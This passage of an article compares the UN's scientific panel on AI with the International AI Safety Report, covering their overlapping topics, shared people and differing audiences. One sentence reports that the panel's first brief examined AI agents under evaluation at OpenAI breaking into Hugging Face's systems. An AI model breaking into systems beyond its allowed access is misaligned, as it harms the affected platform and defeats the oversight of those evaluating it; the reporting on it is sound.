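In practice they overlap a good deal. General-purpose AI is also the main topic of the UN's preliminary report, which discusses cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and the difficulty of testing models. In July 2026 the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among likely subjects for its shorter briefs. The first brief, in September, instead covered loss of control and examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)).

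In response to the criticism that its panel duplicates existing work, the UN says the panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses" and provides continuing assessments, unlike "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The UN doesn't mention the safety report, which had already had two full editions and several updates. It has a stronger case that the panel differs in membership, because the panel's reports go to all 193 member states. The panel's executive summary is also available in the UN's six official languages.

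The UN panel's report differs less from the International AI Safety Report than Pouget and colleagues expected when they recommended two reports in 2024. They expected the UN's report to be the slower of the two, with governments involved in the drafting. But like the International AI Safety Report, it comes out every year, and governments have no hand in the text.

The two also share people. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the 2026 safety report lists Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the panel, among its contributors. This overlap should make it easier to avoid repetition. But a minister who hears the same warning from both shouldn't treat it as coming from two independent sources, even though 39 other people had a say in the UN version.

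The UN panel also relies on the safety report, citing the 2026 edition for one of its own main themes, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the science is clear or risk acting too late. If Britain stopped hosting the safety report, the UN panel would have the mandate to take over the report's subject but would lose a source it now uses.
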